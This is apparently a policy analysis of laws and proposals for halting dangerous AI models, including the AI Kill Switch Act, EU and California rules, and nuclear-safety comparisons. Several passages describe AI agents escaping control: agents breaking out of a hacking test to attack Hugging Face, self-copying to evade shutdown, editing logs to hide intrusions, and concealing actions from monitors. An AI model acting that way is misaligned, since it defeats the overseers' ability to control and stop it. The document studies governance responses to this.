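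Neither act lets the receiving agency order a developer to stop a model. If lives are in imminent danger, the developer must also alert an authority with jurisdiction, such as the police, within 24 hours. That authority could force a halt only under some other law. Perez cites Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena's argument that such reports may stay with state agencies that lack the expertise and authority to respond. An early report is still useful if the agency can quickly reach someone with the authority to respond, but neither act identifies who that is.

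The World Internet Conference examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

### Seven of forty instruments

Of the forty statutes, standards, international agreements and company policies in Perez's survey, only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping. Five are the laws in the table above, one is the EU AI Act, and the seventh is California's AI Transparency Act, which requires certain AI-generated content to carry a disclosure of its origin. If a provider learns that a licensee has altered the licensed system so that it can no longer include the disclosure, the provider must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. The law can specify who must act, what triggers the duty and how quickly they must act partly because a missing disclosure is much easier to verify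 than a dangerous capability.

Perez included instruments whose main task is to govern AI systems or services. He left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that only ban a certain output. He counted provisions that authorize or require interrupting a system or service, or that require someone to be able to interrupt it, but not provisions that only suspend one user. He also counted laws that had passed but were not yet in force, so the total includes the EU's stop-button provision.

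These choices make stop requirements look somewhat rarer than they are. Thirteen of the forty are state laws on companion chatbots, which address much the same problem and contain no stop requirement. Counting them as one, as Perez's table does, would make the result seven of 28. At least ten more are voluntary standards, principles or company policies, which could not bind anyone. The survey also leaves out general laws that officials have used to halt AI, including the export controls behind the withdrawal of Fable 5. More importantly, it finds that only three of the seven, the EU and Vietnamese laws and South Korea's older act, provide for stopping a system in operation, and that none of the forty covers the chips or the power supply.

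### Whether overlapping duties help

Perez mainly criticizes these laws for spreading the power to halt a model among many parties without setting up a way for them to act together. The EU Act involves an overseer, a deployer, a provider and an authority. In South Korea any agency can make the request, so no particular agency has to. A June 2026 US executive order gives AI security tasks to five senior officials without naming a lead.

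The best argument for overlap is that it protects the public when one party fails. Martin Landau argued more generally in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) that government can be more reliable than any of its parts if several bodies can do the same job.

Under the AI Act, the deployer and the regulator both rely on documents the provider wrote, and extra checks help less when they share a source, as with Microsoft and OpenAI's joint board. Suppose the provider, deployer and regulator each miss 40% of dangers. If their errors were independent, all three would miss the same danger about 6% of the time. If half of each party's misses came from a shared error in the documents, that figure would rise to about 21%. Scott Sagan, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), warned that backups can also diffuse responsibility, as people come to rely on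 them.

This reliance may also change what companies spend on safety. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari modeled a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. They found that a weak safety standard binding only the specialist could make the final product less safe than having no standard at all.

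A law that sets a safety standard only for the specialist can reduce total safety, as an invented example shows. Without the law, the developer supplies five units of safety and the specialist adds three, for a total of eight. The law then requires the specialist's product to reach seven. The developer can now cut its contribution to two, because the specialist must make up the other five, and the total falls to seven. Without the law, the developer would not have risked cutting so far, since the specialist might not have made up the difference and the product would then have sold poorly. The researchers also found that a suitable standard binding both companies could improve safety and benefit both, because each could rely on the other's effort.

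The model is theoretical, treats safety as a single quantity and concerns work done before release. Its logic may still apply to stopping an AI system after release. If only deployers had to suspend a dangerous system, a developer might spend less on detecting faults because the duty to stop would fall on its customers. That possibility is a reason to place duties on more than one company, as the EU Act will once its high-risk rules apply.

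Perez also opposes putting one authority in charge of every halting point, which he argues would face the same coordination problem by itself. His criticism is therefore strongest against overlapping powers with no default decision-maker. South Korea could let every agency keep its power to request a shutdown but name one that must decide if no other has acted. An agency that learned of a danger first could still act at once, and the named agency could not assume that another would.

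In the EU, the largest gap is between one deployer suspending its own use of a system and a halt for everyone. Perez would have deployers report serious incidents to the provider and the authority at the same time. He would also require the authority to evaluate a system when a deployer presents credible evidence of danger, and to give a decision with reasons by a fixed deadline. If that deadline were two days, the authority would have to decide promptly after the ambulance company's report whether other ambulance services could safely keep using the software. The software firm would still have its own duty to act in the meantime.

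## Government powers to order a halt, existing and proposed

No federal statute written for AI gives a US official the power to stop a dangerous model. To stop one, an official has to use a law meant for something else, such as foreign trade, war production or electricity supply. Several proposals from the second half of 2026 would create a dedicated power.

### Existing US powers

| Power | Who decides | Trigger | Who must obey | Likely speed | Main doubt |
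|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Commerce Department | National security or foreign policy reasons to restrict an export | The company supplying the technology | Hours | Whether using a hosted model counts as an export |
| Emergency economic powers | President | A declared emergency over a threat largely from abroad | Anyone under US jurisdiction who deals with the foreign party | Days to weeks | They require a foreign interest and exempt information |
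| Technology-supply-chain rules | Commerce secretary | Undue risk from a foreign adversary's technology | Companies that supply or use it in the US | Months | They do not cover American developers |
| Defense Production Act | President or a cabinet secretary | A national defense need | Companies that supply goods, services or facilities | Days | Congress wrote it to obtain production, not to stop it |
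| Communications Act, section 706 | President | War or a threat of war, for wired networks | Operators of communication facilities | Hours, on paper | Whether a data center is such a facility |
| Electricity emergency orders | Energy secretary | A power shortage or a threat to the grid | Utilities, grid operators and some users | Hours to days | They exist to keep the grid working |
| Court injunction | Judge | A legal claim and likely irreparable harm | The defendant and those acting with it | Hours to weeks | Somebody must have a valid claim |

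Only the speed for export controls comes from an actual AI case. The others are estimates from how each law works.

The Commerce Department can impose an export license requirement by writing to a single company, without first publishing a rule. It used this power to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026, citing what Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls "undefined national security concerns". Congress has exempted most export decisions from the ordinary process for challenging an agency in court, so a company is unlikely to overturn such a letter quickly. But an export means sending goods, software or technology abroad, or releasing technology to a foreigner, and a customer who types a question into a hosted model receives an answer, not the model. Even if Commerce is right that this counts as an export, the power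 could not stop a dangerous model that served only verified Americans.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 also depends on a foreign connection. Once the president declares a national emergency, he can block transactions in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. He could probably use it to cut off a foreign company's agent running on rented American servers, but not an American company's runaway model. The act exempts exchanges of information, and in 2020 federal judges relied on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok. A developer could argue that the exemption also covers a chatbot's answers.

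Commerce's supply-chain rules are based on the same act and cover technology from companies that a foreign adversary controls. The department first used them to ban a company's products in June 2024. The ban applied to the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, but the department let the company keep sending updates to American customers for another three months.

Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the US government can make companies fill defense orders before others and can allocate scarce materials, services and facilities. A president might try to stop a model by assigning the data center chips it runs on to defense work, but a court could see this as a pretext if nobody needed the chips. The closest precedent is from 2020, when the government used the act to restrict exports of masks and gloves, though the purpose of that order was to secure supplies.

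Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close communication facilities. The president can close radio facilities after proclaiming a national emergency. Closing wired facilities, which would include most internet connections, requires the president to proclaim a war or a threat of war, and the government must compensate the owners. An AI agent robbing hospitals would not meet that requirement unless a foreign state were behind it. No president is known to have used the section against the internet.

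According to a more optimistic statement quoted on the AI Futures Project's blog, the US government could already require companies to pace frontier AI development "with essentially no further preparation". That could be true if officials and companies have weeks to negotiate a slowdown. In an emergency, a company that doubts whether an old statute applies can use up the available time by seeking clarification.

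### Why officials could not cut the power in time

Colgan and colleagues examined whether the government could cut electricity to an AI system that it decided had escaped its operator's control. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do so fast enough. They considered a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable machines, because officials might disregard the legal obstacles in a catastrophe. They found five ways an order could fail, including trouble locating the machines, on-site backup power, and uncertainty about which law and which institution apply.

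It is unclear when federal electricity law would let the government cut power to a data center running a harmful AI agent. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the energy secretary can order companies to generate, deliver or transmit power in an emergency. The Energy Department has mostly used it to keep power plants running. The newer section 215A lets the secretary order emergency measures for up to 15 days at a time, after the president has identified a "grid security emergency". A malicious cyberattack on the grid would qualify. The secretary might then be able to disconnect a data center from which an agent was attacking the grid, though lawyers could dispute whether software acts maliciously. If the agent was attacking only hospitals, neither section would clearly apply, because the grid would be in no danger.

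If companies won't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the courts are the realistic route. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side when the harm is immediate and irreparable. The order lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it or the other side consents to an extension.

American courts have already helped to halt harmful software. In April 2011 the Justice Department sued the unnamed operators of Coreflood, a network of infected computers that stole banking details. A judge let the government replace the criminals' servers with one that sent the malware a command to stop running. But investigators had prepared the case in advance, and it rested on fraud and illegal interception, both committed deliberately. When an AI agent causes harm that nobody intended, government lawyers may struggle to find a law that anyone has broken.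 A hospital harmed by the agent could sue for negligence, but only if it could identify whom to sue.

A judge must also address the order to someone who can carry it out. Colgan and colleagues distinguish loss of control from misuse and ordinary failure, where there is an owner officials can order to act. If the owner has lost control, the judge has to find the host or data center operator instead and justify an order against a company that may have done nothing wrong.

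The Brown finding concerns only compulsion, and most data center operators would probably help if officials called with credible evidence. Colgan and colleagues also accept that a power cut is unlikely to work against an agent that can copy itself elsewhere before anyone can detect it and issue an order. A faster legal process for cutting power would therefore help only when the agent stays where it is and the operators refuse to help or cannot be reached.

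### Britain's general emergency power

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is much broader. It lets the government make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Damage to human welfare includes disruption to health services, money, energy and communications, so an AI agent disabling hospitals could qualify. The monarch normally makes the regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if going through the monarch would cause serious delay.

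The regulations can do almost anything an act of Parliament could, which would presumably include ordering a British data center to disconnect a server. The act allows them only if the need is urgent, existing laws are too slow or too weak, and the measures are proportionate. They lapse after 30 days, or within seven days of reaching Parliament if it does not approve them.

The British government did not use these powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so nobody knows how quickly a minister could use them against an AI system. If the model were running in Virginia, ministers could do little more than block access to it from Britain. Still, they could use these powers against a runaway agent without having to stretch laws written for exports or power shortages.

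### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives received the AI Kill Switch Act as H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026, from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. The text in U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers a company that meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, or a product that incorporates one.
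- It offers the system to others through a hosted service or similar means.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year.

The largest developers would qualify, and a cloud host that sells access to their models might too, but a small company that rents a server for its agent would not. The homeland security secretary, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year.

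Each covered company would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. It would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. The secretary could order any of these halts after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, provided the order was proportionate.

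The sponsors' announcement, Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The text is narrower, because the secretary must first determine that a covered incident "has occurred". There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
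- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

The secretary could sometimes order a halt before anyone was hurt, because unintended conduct is the only kind of covered incident that must cause harm before she can act. For example, she could order one if an agent edited its log to hide a break-in. But a dangerous capability alone would not be enough, and nobody alleged a covered incident when the government wanted Fable 5 withdrawn.

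The definition of an incident also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking a hacking test, so OpenAI could argue that the attack did not count. The secretary could reply that the agents had left the test environment when they broke into another company. The sponsors' copy of the bill is dated July 13, before either company had disclosed the attack, which may explain why the exclusion is so broad. The secretary could not narrow the exclusion by rule, because the power to update definitions does not cover the definition of an incident. A short amendment could make the definition cover any case in which a system under test affects someone outside the test.

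#### Who would give the order

Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, raised the political objection that the Trump administration would decide when to use the shutdown power. An administration could threaten a halt to punish a company it disliked, or spare a company it favored. The bill's defenders could point to the defined trigger, the report the secretary must send Congress after every order, and court review. Consultation is a weaker safeguard because the president appoints all three officials.

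These limits would apply only to the new power. The bill leaves export controls unchanged, so an official who could not show that an incident had occurred could still send a letter like the one Anthropic received. To protect companies from political pressure, Congress would have to limit the old powers as well as define the new one.

Another concern is expertise, because CISA defends computer networks, while the government's main AI testers work at CAISI, in the Commerce Department. Consulting the commerce secretary could bring them in, but the bill does not require their technical opinion. Even with better advice, officials could still make mistakes. They consulted the NSA before the June order, but outside specialists still thought the officials had misread the evidence.

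The secretary would also have to direct the order to whoever controls the right halting point, but the bill lets her order only "the covered entity at issue". An order to the developer would not stop a licensed copy of the model that a small firm was running on leased machines, and the firm and the owner of the machines might both fall outside the bill. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should decide instead of how to carry out the decision. The bill partly meets that criticism by requiring covered companies, but no others, to keep a working switch.

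#### What happens to the people who depend on the model

A halt can endanger people if a hospital or a bank relies on the model. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports concern about business continuity. Under the bill, the secretary must consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability, or moving customers to a backup system or an earlier version. She must also consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, but she does not have to require any substitute.

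Substitutes work best when only one model has the fault. If an update made the model dangerous, the earlier version may be safe. If every leading model shares the weakness, as Anthropic maintained about the flaw in Fable 5, moving customers to a rival would keep the service running without removing the danger. A backup also needs enough spare computing capacity for all the customers who switch at once. A hospital would be wise to test its substitute before an emergency, because a model that gives slightly different answers could also disrupt its work.

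#### Review, penalties and the missing end date

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The secretary would then have to verify that it had. This verification improves on the EU's AI Act, which doesn't require anyone to confirm that a system has stopped.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The secretary would have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. A company that used the full 48 hours might wait seven days and get no explanation. It could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court.

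Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. For the smallest company the bill covers, $20 million is about 15 days' revenue from the technology. But a company earning $100 million a day from its model would lose more by obeying than by paying the fine, so the secretary might have to rely on a lawsuit by the attorney general against the largest developers.

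The bill does not state when an order expires or what a company must prove to restart its model. Older emergency laws limit a restraining order without notice to 14 days, a grid security order to 15 and British emergency regulations to 30. Time limits are useful partly because a shorter halt can be justified on weaker evidence. Suppose a halt costs $50 million a day and would prevent $2 billion in damage if the model is dangerous. A three-day halt costs $150 million, so it is worth ordering if the chance of danger is above 7.5%. A 19-day halt, about as long as Fable 5 was offline, costs $950 million, so the chance would have to be above 47.5%. The example assumes that three days are enough to find and fix the fault. If they are not, the secretary should have to renew the order and show what the investigation has found so far.

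PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists the bill as in committee. Unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters would have to introduce it again.

### California's November recommendations

*Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 two years earlier, revived the "kill switch" idea in September 2026 amid alarm over AI agents that had escaped control. His executive order led to recommendations on November 18.

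Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes proposals that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Companies would have to develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models and report more kinds of incidents. The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, and independent organizations would test models during training, development and deployment.

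The governor's summary gives the power to "the state" without naming an official or defining an emergency. The legislature would have to settle both points. If it gave the power to several agencies, each could wait for another to use it. The Office of Emergency Services is an obvious candidate, since it already receives incident reports under SB 53 and advised on the recommendations. Its staff are used to responding at short notice but may not understand AI models.

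Two laws that Newsom signed in September could help supply that expertise. One creates a framework for independent organizations that assess AI models, and the other sets up a registry of AI auditors. Outside verification would also let someone find a broken switch before an emergency, whereas the federal bill does not require an audit until after an order.

California has unusual influence because so many AI companies are based there. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) counts 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies in the state. But their data centers and customers are often elsewhere. An order to shut down a model everywhere would take it away from people who have no vote in California, and a company could challenge the state's right to do that. If the state ordered a halt only for Californians, customers elsewhere could keep using the model, but an agent running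 in Texas would also keep running.

Congress could also take the decision away from the states. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would require AI companies to take care to prevent harm, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. If the federal government were then slow to use its power, or didn't use it, no state could step in. But if Washington and all 50 states could each stop the same model, a mistaken halt would be more likely.

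The recommendations are not yet law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator have introduced a bill to slow AI development with "speed limits", so parts of the program may continue under the next governor.

### Amodei's outline

Dario Amodei, whose company had lost its two best models to a government order in June, proposed in November giving the government the power to block models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a general pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable" and bases its outline for federal legislation on five principles: risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on AI's use in improving itself, and control of the overall pace of progress.

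*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Amodei's proposal on testing, which includes a power to halt. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test leading models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. If the risk to the public was unacceptable, the government could block a model's commercial release, or a company's internal training and use of it. Amodei wants such decisions to follow "a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic had raised the same concern about the June order, so he has an interest in this safeguard, but it would protect every developer.

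The outline would reach internal models more clearly than the AI Kill Switch Act, which matters because an unreleased model carried out most of the July attack. But the outline names no agency, and although it expressly covers blocking a release, it doesn't mention withdrawing a model already on sale. The process could also be slow. A month of argument before a release would delay a product, but during an attack it would make the power useless. A law could allow an immediate halt of a few days and require the full process for anything longer.

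Anthropic had reportedly favored a stricter trigger in October. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) describes a draft the company showed lawmakers that would have limited government action to imminent, catastrophic risks. Critics objected that it let technology companies decide how many deaths were acceptable. The phrase "unacceptable risk to the public" avoids that objection but gives officials much more discretion, so the process would have to guard against misuse.

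### Companies that wait for an order

| Proposal | Who could order a halt | Must the official act? | What companies must do without an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | No, the secretary "may order" | Keep a working means of shutdown; report incidents within 15 days |
| California's recommendations | "The state" | No, it would have the authority | Follow state standards; keep verified shutdown protocols; report incidents |
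| Amodei's outline | "The government" | No, it would have the "ability to block" | Assess risks; disclose serious incidents; submit to testing; admit evaluators |

All three proposals would let officials halt a model without requiring them to do so. None clearly requires a company to halt its own model before it is ordered to, though California could write such a duty into its shutdown protocols. The EU's AI Act will impose duties on both regulators and companies once its high-risk rules apply.

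Naming an official who can order a halt may make companies slower to act on their own. A developer that halts its model voluntarily may have to compensate customers and explain the decision to investors, while one that obeys an order can tell both groups it had no choice. The official may also not know that an incident is happening. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days, but under the AI Kill Switch Act a developer could wait 15 days before reporting an incident.

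The 2026 episodes are little help in judging this risk, because neither Anthropic in June nor OpenAI in July and September was subject to a law that named an official to decide.

Amodei's outline would partly solve this by keeping companies liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even if they complied with every AI regulation. A developer that saw an attack and waited for instructions could then have to pay the victims. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed that liability is vital but thought it was not enough on its own. Lawsuits take years, and a company may not be able to pay for a catastrophe. The law could address the problem more directly by stating that the official's power does not relieve the company of its own duty to halt, and by requiring a report within hours while an incident is continuing.

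The official's side is harder to fix. Requiring a halt after every covered incident would cause many needless halts, because an agent that hides even a trivial shortcut from its monitor has technically concealed an action. It would be safer to require a decision. For example, the secretary could have six hours after a credible report to order a halt or record why none was needed. She could still leave the model running, but would be accountable for that decision.

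## Nuclear safety and the operator's prime responsibility

A law that lets an official halt a dangerous system may tempt the company running it to wait for instructions. Nuclear safety law tries to prevent this by making a plant's operator mainly responsible for safety, even though a regulator can also shut the plant down.

### A responsibility the operator cannot hand over

*Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006), from the International Atomic Energy Agency, sets out ten principles. The first is that the "prime responsibility for safety" must rest with the person or organization responsible for the facility or activity that creates the radiation risk. For a power plant, that is normally the licensee, the company that a national regulator has authorized to operate it. The licensee keeps this responsibility for the life of the plant and cannot delegate it.

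Designers, manufacturers and contractors have their own duties, but the licensee must still verify the design and quality of what they supply. If a supplier delivers a faulty valve, the licensee may have a claim against the supplier, but it cannot excuse a resulting accident by blaming the supplier. The principle also applies to anyone who runs a facility without a license. A company that loses its license normally keeps the responsibility, according to the IAEA's *Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations*. This makes sense because nuclear fuel needs cooling long after a reactor stops.

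The IAEA's principles are voluntary for states, but the 1994 *Convention on Nuclear Safety* binds the countries that join it. Article 9 requires each of them to ensure that the license holder has prime responsibility for safety and meets it. Article 8 requires a regulator with adequate authority, staff and money, separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy.

The regulator therefore supervises the operator without taking over its responsibility, and keeps its own power to halt the plant. In 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. If the NRC finds a plant's emergency preparations inadequate and the operator does not correct them within four months, US regulations require the commission to decide whether to close the plant until they are corrected or let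 it keep running.

Another rule requires the operator of a plant that uses the newer US earthquake standards to shut down, without an order, after shaking above a set level. Before restarting, the operator must show the NRC that the earthquake has not damaged anything needed for safe operation.

### Authority in the control room

Prime responsibility belongs to a company, but people on duty have to carry it out. US rules let only licensed operators handle a reactor's controls, and one must be at the controls whenever the reactor is running. A plant with one running reactor needs at least two operators and two senior operators on every shift. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Conditions of licenses* limits each operator's license to a particular plant and bars its transfer. Plant procedures generally let the operator at the controls shut the reactor down when its safety is in doubt, without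 first consulting a manager.

In an emergency, operators may even break the terms of the plant's license if the public needs immediate protection and no permitted action that would provide it is immediately apparent. At minimum, a licensed senior operator must approve the departure beforehand, and the plant must tell the NRC within an hour. Without this rule, a crew might hesitate to take the only useful action because the license, written for foreseeable events, forbids it.

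The NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a notice of proposed guidance, explains who may approve such a departure. Any licensed senior operator can approve it, but if more senior company staff are available, the decision passes to them, even if they have no operator's license. The crew can therefore act when no manager is available, but a manager who is available could still make the wrong decision.

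### Claims against one company

Nuclear law also places liability for accidents on the operator, an arrangement lawyers call channeling. Under the Paris Convention of 1960, whose amended text appears in NEA's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2022), people harmed by a nuclear accident can claim only from the plant's operator or, where national law allows, its insurer. They do not have to prove that the operator was careless. The operator can recover the money from a supplier only if their contract expressly allows it, but can also recover it from an individual who meant to cause the damage.

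Channeling spares victims a long dispute over which company was at fault, and suppliers do not each have to insure against the same accident. It also gives the operator a reason to act early, because the operator cannot reduce what it owes by arguing that a contractor should have stepped in. But suppliers that face no claims have less reason to spend money on safety. This could backfire as in the model described earlier, in which a developer cuts its own safety effort because a specialist must make up the difference.

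A cap on liability weakens the operator's incentive too. The Paris Convention lets countries set one, normally at no less than €700 million. Suppose a shutdown would cost €50 million and remove a 5% chance of an accident causing €20 billion in damage. The shutdown would prevent €1 billion in expected damage, so it is worthwhile for society. But an operator with a €700 million cap would expect to pay only €35 million in claims, less than the cost of the shutdown. It might still shut down to save its plant, but a company whose AI agent attacks a stranger's computers may have no property of its own at risk.

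### Seawater at Fukushima Daiichi

Japan already had the rule of prime responsibility when an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant on March 11, 2011. A law passed after a 1999 accident made nuclear operators responsible for preventing a disaster and for keeping one from growing. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had sole and unlimited legal liability for nuclear damage. Its emergency plan left specific decisions to the site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, and let him take urgent steps outside his normal authority. The head office was to provide advice and supplies. *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*, a chapter of a government inquiry's interim report, describes these arrangements.

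The running reactors had shut down automatically, but their fuel was still producing heat, and the tsunami had cut the power needed to cool it. Workers pumped fresh water into Unit 1 from a fire engine. As that ran low, Yoshida turned to seawater, which TEPCO knew might leave the reactor unusable. The main events of March 12 come from TEPCO's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit Seawater Injection Timeline and Discontinuance*:

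| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12:00 | Yoshida orders preparations for seawater, and TEPCO's president approves |
| 14:54 | Yoshida orders the switch to seawater |
| 15:36 | An explosion in the reactor building damages the hoses |
| 18:05 | TEPCO staff hear that the industry minister has ordered the injection under the law |
| 19:04 | The injection begins |
| 19:25 | TEPCO's liaison reports that the prime minister's office has not yet approved, and the company decides to suspend the injection |
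| Afterward | Yoshida continues it |

The liaison did not report that anyone had forbidden the injection, and the minister responsible had ordered it at least 80 minutes earlier. TEPCO's executives nevertheless felt unable to continue without the prime minister's approval. A press report, *Nuke plant manager ignores bosses, pumps in seawater after order to halt*, attributes their decision to their sense of the mood at his office. The liaison expected to get approval quickly, so the executives may have thought a short pause would do little harm.

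Yoshida thought cooling the reactor was more important. He told workers to ignore the order he was about to give, then ordered them to stop pumping, according to The Japan Times' *Disregard Tepco order, boss told plant workers* (2011). They kept pumping. TEPCO later concluded that much of the water had leaked before reaching the core, so the episode is better evidence of how the parties made decisions than of how much this decision mattered.

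TEPCO and the government inquiry also disagreed about Yoshida's authority. According to the same press report, TEPCO maintained that using seawater was important enough to need the president's approval, while the inquiry found that the emergency plan left such decisions to the superintendent. Yoshida had the authority under either account, because the president had approved the use of seawater that the crew was preparing that afternoon.

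### What the inquiries found

The government inquiry's final report, in a chapter also titled *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*, found that advice from the prime minister's office usually made little difference because Yoshida had already reached the same conclusion. But when the advice conflicted with what the plant and head office thought necessary, they gave it considerable weight. The advice affected how they handled Units 2 and 3, as well as the dispute over Unit 1.

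TEPCO had planned to report to the nuclear regulator and had not expected to need a liaison with the prime minister. It sent a senior executive, Ichiro Takekuro, and three colleagues to explain the situation, and they ended up relaying information and advice. The regulator was poorly placed to correct misunderstandings. Most of its emergency staff did not know that TEPCO's head office had a live video link to the plant, and they often gave instructions for things workers had already done.

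Japan's parliament appointed its own commission, which found that the roles of the government, the regulators and TEPCO were not clearly separated (NAIIC, 2012). It also criticized the prime minister, Naoto Kan, for visiting the plant on the morning of March 12, which took up the staff's time and confused the line of command. Kan had a reason to go, since very little information was reaching his office, but the visit reinforced the impression that he was directing the work.

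Assigning prime responsibility on paper thus did not prevent confusion. The executives were waiting for permission they did not need, and they tried to stop a person who was already doing the job. This differs from diffusion of responsibility, in which people wait for someone else to act. Yoshida's authority helped only because he was willing to deceive his superiors, and a superintendent who was wrong could have deceived them just as easily. The NRC's guidance might not have helped him either, because more senior staff were available by video.

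Everyone therefore needs to know who the duty-holder is, who can overrule it and how. If the emergency plan had required a named official to give any order to stop cooling in writing, TEPCO could not have mistaken a missing approval for an order to stop.

A company can also lose its sense of responsibility long before an emergency. Ten years after the accident, another inquiry contrasted two styles of regulation. Under the first, which Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) calls the "homework" style, the regulator sets tasks and treats a plant that completes them as safe. Under the second, the regulator sets a goal, such as protecting residents in an accident, and the operator has to work out how to meet it. An operator used to homework may stop looking for dangers that the regulator has not mentioned. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it treated a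 passed government test as proof that its model was safe.

### Who would hold the license for an AI model

No license to operate an AI model exists in the United States, so applying the nuclear rule means imagining one. Take the earlier case in which a developer trains a model, a second company leases out the machines, and a mid-sized firm adapts the model for commercial hacking work. The nuclear rule places responsibility on whoever runs the activity that creates the risk. That would be the mid-sized firm, with the developer in the position of a reactor manufacturer and the host in that of a landlord. Other business arrangements give different answers:

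| Arrangement | Likely license holder | What it could not do alone |
|---|---|---|
| A developer serves its own model from rented machines | Developer | Disconnect the machines if it loses control of its own systems |
| A cloud host runs a developer's model and sells access, as Amazon does on Bedrock | Cloud host | Retrain the model or halt it on other services |
| A firm adapts a model and runs it on leased machines | The firm | Repair the original model or halt other copies |
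| An agent copies itself to machines whose owners do not know it is there | Nobody, in practice | |

The firm that adapts the model would be a weak license holder. It may not understand why the model behaves as it does, and other firms running the same model could have the same fault without knowing it. Article 25 of the EU's AI Act causes a similar problem when it moves a provider's duties to a company that repurposes a system. A nuclear regulator would refuse a license to any company that lacked the necessary skills. US law also requires nuclear suppliers to report serious defects in safety equipment, even though the operator is responsible for running the plant.

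The developer would also need a license for its research. Under the nuclear rule, OpenAI would clearly have had prime responsibility for stopping the models in the July attack on Hugging Face, because it trained them, ran the tests and controlled the systems that could stop them.

The nuclear safety concept of an "orphan source" is useful for dealing with runaway AI agents. An orphan source is radioactive material that has been lost, abandoned or stolen, or that was never under regulatory control. The IAEA's principles make governments responsible for controlling sources that no other organization is responsible for. An AI law could similarly name an agency to deal with agents that have no identifiable operator. The law should not release the original operator from responsibility, because a company could then escape its duty by losing control of its agent.

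### Arguments over the comparison

At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman proposed something close to nuclear licensing, with an agency that would license AI work above a certain scale and revoke licenses if necessary. That month he, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that the most advanced projects would eventually need an international body like the IAEA that could inspect systems and require audits. The IAEA comparison is inexact because national regulators, not the IAEA, license power reactors and order them to shut down.

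Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who specializes in the safety of critical systems, also supported nuclear-style rules in *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (2023). Her case relies more on the burden of proof than on outside inspection. A nuclear company has to show with evidence that its plant is safe before running it, and she thought AI developers should have to do the same.

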